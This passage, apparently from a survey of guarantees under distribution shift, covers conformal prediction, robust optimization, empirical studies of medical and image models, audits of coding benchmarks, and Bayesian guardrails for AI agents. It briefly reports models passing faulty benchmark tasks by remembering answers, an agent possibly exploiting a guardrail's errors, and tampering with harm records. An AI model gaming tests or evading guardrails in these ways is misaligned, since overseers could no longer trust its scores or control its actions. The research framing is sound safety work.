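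3. If there is such a polynomial, find a threshold that its absolute value exceeds far more often in deployment than in training. Refuse the cases above the threshold that have the label in question.
4. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each round removes a far larger share of the deployment cases than of the training cases, so few training cases are lost. The proof needs only a small average gap between the upper and lower polynomials, not a small average squared gap. For DNF formulas of size s under uniform inputs, this weaker requirement reduces the running time at a fixed accuracy from about d^√s to d^O(log² s). If the constants are 1 and the logarithm is natural, the new exponent is smaller only when s is above about 5,500.

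With η now the largest refusal rate allowed under P, the method limits the error term to

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and deployment parts of λ. If λ_train, λ_test and opt are each 0.1% and η is 5%, this comes to 4.1% + ε. Allowing fewer refusals increases the middle term, because the method then tolerates larger differences between deployment and training.

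### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives up the single answer. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a stated rate, such as 95%. It works with any trained model, however inaccurate, and needs n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y looks wrong for case x, such as 1 minus the model's probability for y.
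2. Compute the scores of the calibration cases with their true labels, and sort them.
3. For a permitted miss rate α, let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every label with a score of at most q.

The proof needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 cases (the calibration cases and the new one) is equally likely. I.i.d. cases are exchangeable, and so are cards drawn from a shuffled deck, even though the draws are not independent. If there are no ties, the new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, q is the 950th lowest calibration score, and the new score is at most q with probability at least 950/1,000.

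The method cannot give a useful zero-risk guarantee, because when α is below 1/(n + 1), the required position is beyond the last calibration score and the method must return every possible label. A bad model also keeps its guarantee, but its prediction sets are large.

The stated rate is an average over all cases, so a method with 95% coverage can still miss every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The rate also doesn't apply separately to sets with one label. If 90% of the sets contain both "yes" and "no", all the misses could fall in the other 10%, and half of those single answers would then be wrong.

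Under drift, the calibration cases and the new case are no longer exchangeable. If the calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q. For example, the earlier rule with the surplus condition "feature 7 is yes" wrongly rejects a group that is very rare in training but makes up 30% of deployment. Probably none of the 26,578 calibration cases belongs to this group. If so, the method always returns the conjunction's single answer, and its coverage in deployment is 70% instead of 95%.

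Under covariate shift, weighting restores the guarantee if the density ratios are known. The method weights each case, including the new one, in proportion to its density ratio and treats the new case's score as infinitely large. In the example, a new member of the group has a weight of 30,000, while the calibration cases have a combined weight of about 18,600. The new case then has 62% of the total weight, far more than the permitted 5%, so the method returns both labels. This result is useless for making a decision, but it shows that evidence is lacking.

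Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the data if the true label arrives after each prediction. It replaces α with a level a that it updates after each prediction, adding γα and, if the set missed the true label, subtracting γ. When a falls below zero, the method returns every label and cannot miss, so a rises again. When a exceeds 1, it returns an empty set, which always misses, so a falls. Since a stays within a fixed range, the share of misses must approach α. Starting from α = 0.05 with γ = 0.01, that share is within one percentage point of 5% after 10,000 predictions, whatever the sequence. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the method may still miss every case in a given week.

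### Preparing for the worst of a chosen set of shifts

Distributionally robust optimization looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over a chosen set of distributions. The set often contains every Q within a certain chi-squared divergence of P. If w is the density ratio, this divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under P. For a rule with error rate ε under P and any Q whose divergence is at most ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

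error under Q ≤ ε + √(ρ · ε(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.1% and ρ = 1, the bound is about 3.3%, and if ε is zero, the bound is zero. For the rule with the surplus condition, ε is 0.001% and the actual shift has a divergence of about 9,000, so the bound is 30%, exactly the error rate in deployment. An analyst who had allowed only for ρ = 1 would have obtained a bound of 0.3%, and could not have told from the training data or the optimization that the chosen set was too small.

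When each prediction counts as simply right or wrong, robust training over this set cannot improve on ordinary risk minimization. The worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error ε and never falls as ε rises, so the rule with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Robust training can help when losses vary in size or when the set of distributions is narrower. For example, if the set contains every mixture of certain named groups, the worst-case error is the highest error in any one group, which can be measured using labelled cases from each group.

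On a finite sample, the worst-case distribution in robust optimization is a re-weighting of the training examples. Like importance weighting, the method therefore gives no reason to reject a rule that fits every example, and it cannot protect a group missing from the sample.

Computation is another limit. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all algorithms with proved bounds on the loss require it to be convex, or curved upwards like a bowl. The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex. For neural networks, earlier methods guaranteed only that training reaches a point where small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the loss, and this guarantee is too weak even for a single ReLU unit.

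Li and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns one neuron from on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Instead of setting a fixed limit ρ, they subtract a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence. Under the distribution that is worst for the best neuron, the learned neuron's squared error is at most a constant times the best neuron's, plus ε. The proof assumes that this distribution has well-behaved tails and satisfies a margin-like condition. The penalty must also be large enough to keep the divergence below a constant, which excludes shifts as large as the one in the running example.

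### Looking for relations that stay the same

Invariant prediction uses labelled data from several training environments, such as different hospitals, and relies on features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time in every hospital. Staff use portable scanners for the sickest patients, so the type of scanner also predicts the diagnosis, with 95% accuracy in one hospital and 85% in another. A learner trained on the pooled data relies on the scanner type, but an invariant learner discards it because its accuracy varies. If a third hospital uses portable scanners mostly for healthy patients, the invariant learner is still 80% accurate there.

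The guarantee assumes that the relation stays the same in deployment. If both training hospitals had the same scanner policy, scanner type would look just as invariant as the shadow.

Even training environments that differ may not be enough for a guarantee. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two misleading measurements contain independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. In hospital A, the first measurement averages y and the second averages zero. In hospital B, the averages are swapped. Neither measurement alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages y in both hospitals, and its sign gives the right label 76% of the time. In a third hospital, where the first measurement averages −y and the second averages zero, the sign of the sum is right only 24% of the time.

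The same can happen with d misleading measurements. A weighted sum of them looks invariant if its average is the same multiple of y in every training hospital. Each hospital gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, so with at most d hospitals, the equations have a solution except in special cases. A learner that searches for the most accurate invariant rule will use such a sum, because it adds information in every training hospital. Ruling out all such sums takes more than d hospitals.

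If the rules can have any form, no number of training hospitals is enough to guarantee accuracy on new kinds of cases. Suppose a rule is invariant and accurate in every training hospital. A second rule that gives the opposite answer only on cases absent from those hospitals has the same training performance and is just as invariant, so the data cannot determine which rule is right for a hospital with only new cases.

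Invariance also adds nothing when a perfect rule exists. Any rule with zero error in every training environment is already optimal in all of them, even if it includes a surplus condition that no training example has removed. Repayment records from a second lender that accepts people with a "no" in feature 7 would help the bank, because they would remove the condition even under ordinary pooled training.

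### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed from deployment | Computation | What it guarantees | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing single cases | Unlabelled sample | Risk-minimization oracle; for known P, polynomial fitting and filtering | Few wrong answers under Q and few refusals under P, if one rule fits both | Many refusals if inputs are new; no sign if the labelling rule changed |
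| Refusing the whole population | Unlabelled sample | Fast for some classes when P is known; exponential for others | Low error under Q if certified, up to a term that grows with λ | Refusal, possibly because of a harmless shift; no sign if λ is large |
| Conformal prediction | None if exchangeable; otherwise density ratios | Sorting scores | Sets that contain the true label at the stated average rate | Large sets if the ratios are right; too many misses, visible only with labels, if they are wrong |
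| Adaptive conformal inference | The true label after every prediction | One small update per case | Stated miss rate in the long run, for any sequence | Runs of misses or of sets with every label |
| Distributionally robust optimization | None, but someone must choose the set of shifts | Efficient mostly for convex losses | Bounded loss for every distribution in the set | No sign if Q lies outside the set |
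| Invariant prediction | None, but labelled data from many training environments | Comparing or fitting rules across environments | The same relation to the label in deployment, if it holds there too | Disagreement between training environments; no sign if only deployment differs |

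## What was measured when models met new data

Several research groups have measured how working systems perform when the assumptions about their data fail. The results show how readily those assumptions fail, even when people try hard to satisfy them. They don't show that any theorem was wrong, because none of these systems had a zero-risk proof. They also don't give a general failure rate, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising drop in performance than an uneventful test.

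### Two rebuilt image tests

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, limited the ImageNet candidates to images uploaded in a similar period, and gave annotators the original instructions. The new sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every existing classifier they tried did worse on the new test sets than on the original ones.

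| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A standard 110-layer network | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | A standard 152-layer network | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

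Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drops, because 10,000 images determine an accuracy to within about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test sets was also an unlikely cause, though they could not exclude a constant loss that affects all models equally. Reuse was more plausible than chance because developers had tuned their models against the same images for years, and the union bound allows for a larger error when people keep the best of more attempts. But if reuse had caused the drops, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the original test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

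That left a difference between the old and new distributions as the explanation. For ImageNet, the researchers traced it to selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image matches its label. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with an average selection frequency of 93%, 3.2 points lower on the set at 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the set at 73%. The researchers had designed the last set to match the original, whose selection frequency they had measured at 71%.

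Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this match was faulty. Recht and colleagues had estimated selection frequencies from about ten annotators per image, which introduced a bias. Similarly, if you flip every coin in a pile of double-headed coins and a pile of fair ones ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem to match the double-headed ones, though further flips would show the difference. A high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a new image than for an original ImageNet image with the same score, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images.

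Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model of the selection process to show that a share c/(n + c) of the new set still looks like the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of annotators and c depends on the spread of the frequencies. With c = 4, as in their illustration, the share is 29% for ten annotators and 9% for forty.

They then collected new judgements from 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder after all. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder images. That weakens the evidence that classifiers fail on new images as clear as the old ones, but a user whose photographs are slightly less clear than ImageNet's would still see the lower accuracy. In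 a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues, the new images that were hardest for the models had little effect on people's average accuracy.

### Pneumonia detection in other hospitals

Studies of medical models usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on how scores are distributed among the sick and among the healthy, so changing only the share of sick patients does not affect it. A drop in AUC therefore means that something other than that share has changed.

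In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested it on new patients.

| Training images | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at the other training source | AUC in Indiana |
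|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The third model's AUC fell the most, but from a score of 0.931 that overstated how well it detected pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as for the models trained on one hospital. It did better on the pooled patients because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34% of images) than at NIH (1.2%), so recognizing the hospital helped to predict the disease. This didn't help in Indiana, where all the images came from a single network, though the third model still had the highest AUC of the three there.

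The failed assumption was that the relation between features and label stays the same. Image features that identify Mount Sinai predict pneumonia in the pooled data but not within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. Testing on that split cannot detect the problem, because these features predict pneumonia in both sets.

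Other differences may have contributed. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, while curators labelled the Indiana images by hand. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on patients too ill to move, and all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's AUC there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The two single-hospital models showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana, but with so few cases the study could have missed one.

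The problem appeared again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that the networks were highly accurate on images from sources used in training but performed poorly on images from other sources. They attributed the difference to features such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position in it.

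A model can also perform worse on new data from the institution where it was developed. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on test images from the data set used to develop it and 0.67 on a second data set from the same institution. The second set ended in January 2022, eleven months after the first did, but the two periods overlapped for most of a year, so time alone may not explain the drop. The researchers also redrew the training set 200 times to see how much the result depended on the split.

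The WILDS benchmark, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues presented in 2021, extends such comparisons to ten data sets. These include tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On every data set, models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse on the new distribution than on the old one, and existing methods for handling shift did not eliminate the difference. A later version added unlabelled data to eight of the data sets, but methods designed to use it had limited success.

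### A sepsis model in use at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

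In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, it flagged a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis.

Part of the gap comes from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model may have predicted billing codes well but sepsis badly. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards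 may give the doctor little new information.

Later studies confirmed the low average AUC and showed that it varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, with 922,754 patients, and obtained an AUC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the lowest AUCs, which suggests that sepsis was harder to predict in their patients.

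The same review found small drops for some models and larger drops for others. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. The AUC of a readmission model fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for an end-of-life model and from 0.77 to 0.62 for a model of missed appointments. Even for the Deterioration Index, the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, because the AUC ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one group of surgical patients.

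Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one site it performed as well as Epic had originally claimed for it.

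A hospital cannot copy another's alert threshold, even when the model has a good AUC. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

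The model's alerts may have affected the labels. The study counted a patient as septic if organ function worsened and clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a clinician to place those orders, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can be counted as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and their co-authors note this risk, but they found that sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions. The hospitals had also already used alerts from the first version, so the switch probably had little effect on the labels.

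Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying the second version at three Massachusetts hospitals while its scores were hidden from clinicians. The AUC over 31,951 hospitalizations was 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how they computed it.

The higher figure uses each hospitalization's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. To pick that eight-hour window, the analyst has to know when sepsis began, which no clinician knows in advance. The lower figure comes from checking every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The first analysis had 6 false alerts for each true one, and the second had 24. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight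 hours, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, perhaps because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

Wong, Currey and their co-authors also evaluated single predictions of sepsis within the next four hours and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Their hospitals had fine-tuned the model and their study used a different definition of sepsis, so the two results do not contradict each other. A buyer cannot tell from an AUC of 0.86 alone how often an alert is right.

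### Coding tests with known answers and faulty grading

A language model's training data may include the test questions and their answers. If it does, the 3/n limit for held-out cases doesn't apply, and a perfect score may mean no more than the Memorize learner's zero training error.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 by having three engineers check each candidate task. It withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

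The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that were difficult for o3. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also contain faults.

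OpenAI also looked for signs that the tasks had appeared in models' training data. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that could only have come from training. Because GPT-5 had the official solution, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced an official solution or the exact wording of a description for some tasks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks this affected for each model, so readers cannot correct the scores for this exposure.

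OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while five engineers per task, in a separate review, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. Faults can lower scores, as when tests reject correct solutions, or raise them, as when tests pass incomplete ones.

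OpenAI ran both audits itself, although it competes on these benchmarks and with two of the companies whose models it questioned. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a narrower outside check that reproduced the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That confirms the measurement, but reproducing a score doesn't show whether the test itself is faulty.

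### What accuracy on old data predicts

On the rebuilt image tests, a model's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy closely. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

which predicts 68.6% for a model that had 80%. The order of the models hardly changed. This is good evidence that progress on the old test was real, and it makes the old test useful for choosing between models.

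Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has accuracy

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Making the test harder raises μ for every classifier, so all of them lose accuracy and their order stays the same. If σ is 1 and μ rises by half a unit, a classifier with 80% falls to 68.7% and one with 60% falls to 46.0%. These values are close to the fitted line, although Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model as the true explanation.

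The two formulas give different predictions for a classifier with 100% accuracy on the original test, the case that matters for a zero-risk claim. The straight line, extended that far, predicts 90.8% accuracy on the new test, an error rate of about 9%, while the skill model predicts 100%. The best ImageNet classifier in the study had an accuracy of 83%, so the data cannot show which formula is right near 100%.

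A line also describes only one shift. The three versions of the new ImageNet test came from the same pool of images, but the average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +2.1 points. To find the line for a hospital or a new group of customers, someone has to label cases from that setting and test several models on them, and the same labels could be used to measure the chosen model's accuracy directly.

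The relation can even reverse when models become more accurate by relying on a feature that predicts the label only in the old data. Zech and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training a model on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set drew half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each source varied between sets.

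| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five models' ranking on new patients from their own hospitals was reversed in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because there were only 39 cases, and neighbouring rows could easily change places. Still, anyone who chose among these models by internal score would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana. A single score cannot describe such models, because part of their apparent skill comes from recognizing the hospital.

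Natural shifts differ in the same way. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy on old and new data for many data sets, including the wildlife photographs in WILDS, but a much weaker one for its tissue slides. The correlation is therefore strong only for some shifts, and no theorem can be used to predict which ones.

### Signs that a team could have noticed

When accuracy changes by 14 points depending on how images are selected, one test score is weak evidence of accuracy on other images. A team can group its test cases by how strongly annotators agree, report accuracy for each group, and compare the mix of groups with the mix among cases the model handles in use. If the team has already used the annotators' scores to select images, it needs new annotators for this comparison.

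**Pneumonia.** The pooled AUC of 0.931 was far above the AUC within either hospital, which should have raised suspicion. Over 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Testing whether a network can identify the hospital requires no diagnoses, but it shows only that a shortcut is available. The network also recognized 96% of the Indiana images, yet the single-hospital models showed no clear drop in performance there.

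The sepsis model predicted billing codes, which is of little use to a hospital that wants to treat sepsis early. That definition of the label was a warning sign before any patient data came in. A silent trial shows the alert rate, the share of correct alerts and the right local threshold. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases, or about 11,000 encounters at an incidence of 3.3%. Repeating the check on recent patients, in date order, would also reveal a decline like the one in the COVID-19 study.

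GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. Solving a task whose description doesn't determine the answer suggests that the model has seen the answer before.

The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with the higher score passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so by their count it passed at least 105 broken tasks. They named weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, either by guessing or remembering what the tests required or because the fault was less serious than the reviewers thought.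 A team can check for passes on broken tasks by reading a random sample of passed tasks as carefully as the failed ones.

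## Guarantees proposed for AI systems, checked assumption by assumption

The models in the previous section came without proofs. Researchers have also proposed guarantees for AI systems, mostly those that could do serious harm. The questions from the first section apply to these guarantees too.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a guardrail can limit the probability of harm when nobody knows exactly how the world works. They start with a list of theories, each giving probabilities for observations and for harm. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data.

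They compare the list to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all members are equally plausible, the committee must rely on whoever predicts the most harm to be sure it doesn't underestimate a danger. If the data make some members less plausible, the committee can give their warnings less weight.

The first result assumes i.i.d. observations. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. If the true theory has a positive prior weight and no two theories on the list give the same distribution of observations, then after some finite number N of observations, the estimate is never below the true probability. This is because the true theory has the largest posterior weight after N observations. The chosen theory has no more weight than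 the true theory but at least as large a product, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

The theorem gives no bound on N, so it resembles a proof of consistency. Before N, the estimate can be far too low. If the true theory has a weight of 1% and predicts harm with probability 50%, the product is 0.005. A rival theory with a weight of 99% and a harm probability of 1% has a larger product, 0.0099, so the guardrail reports a risk of 1% when the true risk is 50%.

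The true theory gains weight relative to a rival faster when their predictions differ more. Each observation adds, on average, the relative entropy between the two theories to the logarithm of the true theory's weight divided by the rival's. If the relative entropy is 0.001 and the rival starts with a million times the weight, the average logarithm reaches zero, which corresponds to equal weights, after about 13,800 observations.

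The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption. Observations may drift and depend on one another, and each theory describes the whole sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

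The guardrail then keeps a shortlist of every theory whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist, and the true harm probability never exceeds the highest harm probability given by any theory on the shortlist. This holds from the first observation, and the guardrail needs data only to become less cautious.

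In the running example, let "harm" mean accepting a case that the true rule rejects, and let the theories be the 3^20 conjunctions with equal prior weights. For δ = 0.01, α must be below about 3 × 10^-12. With clean labels, every conjunction that fits the examples then stays on the shortlist, and the guardrail accepts a case only if all of them accept it. It therefore accepts exactly the same cases as the elimination learner. Like that learner, it never wrongly accepts a case, but it also never corrects its wrongful rejections at the bank that had lent only to people with a "yes" in feature 7.

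The first theorem doesn't cover the bank, because it doesn't allow two theories on one list to give the same distribution of data. The true rule gives the same distribution of past borrowers' records with or without the surplus condition, and the list includes both versions.

Both results assume that the true theory has nonzero prior weight, which is a form of realizability. Suppose a clerk wrongly marks one case as accepted. The true conjunction now contradicts an example, so its weight drops to zero and stays there. The theorem is still correct, because the true theory of these data includes the clerk's errors as well as the conjunction, and that theory was never on the list. Nobody can confirm that a list of theories about the whole world includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are i.i.d., the weight moves to the theories closest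 to the truth in relative entropy. Such a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm. They leave finding bounds that need only partial theories as an open problem.

While the recording works, data also cannot distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm", and a small enough α probably keeps both theories on the shortlist. A guardrail that counts tampering as harm might then prevent the first instance of tampering. If the recording fails, the data fit the second theory better, though it is the wrong one for safety.

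In an experiment with 10,000 episodes per setting, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because limiting the risk of each action does not keep the risk over a whole period of use to the same level. With a 10% risk each, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

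Computation is the other obstacle. Computing an exact posterior is infeasible even for conjunctions over many features, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly. They also list the network's errors as an open problem, because the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

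Language models have become better at computing Bayesian posteriors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested them in a simulated laboratory where the correct posterior was known. Without a reasoning step, the models violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With software tools, they also approximated posteriors that have no exact solution. A guardrail in the real world could not be checked this way, because the correct posterior would not be known.

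### Replacing the posterior with a trained predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The system uses a neural network for inference because exact inference can be intractable, and the paper acknowledges that limited training time may cause problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for Scientist AI's main component, a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is.

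The training data record most text as claims, such as "the author wrote X", so that the predictor can treat the truth of X as a separate question. Training may not reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail then uses the predictor's estimates of harm to decide which answers to release.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would make a specified harm too likely even behind the guardrail:

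P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

When all possible predictors are sorted into bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialization. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound R × C is one in a million. If training favoured dangerous predictors, C could be as large as 1/R, and the bound would be 1.

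The inequality is simple accounting, so the guarantee depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which random predictors rarely do. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They give no measured value of R or C for a real network.

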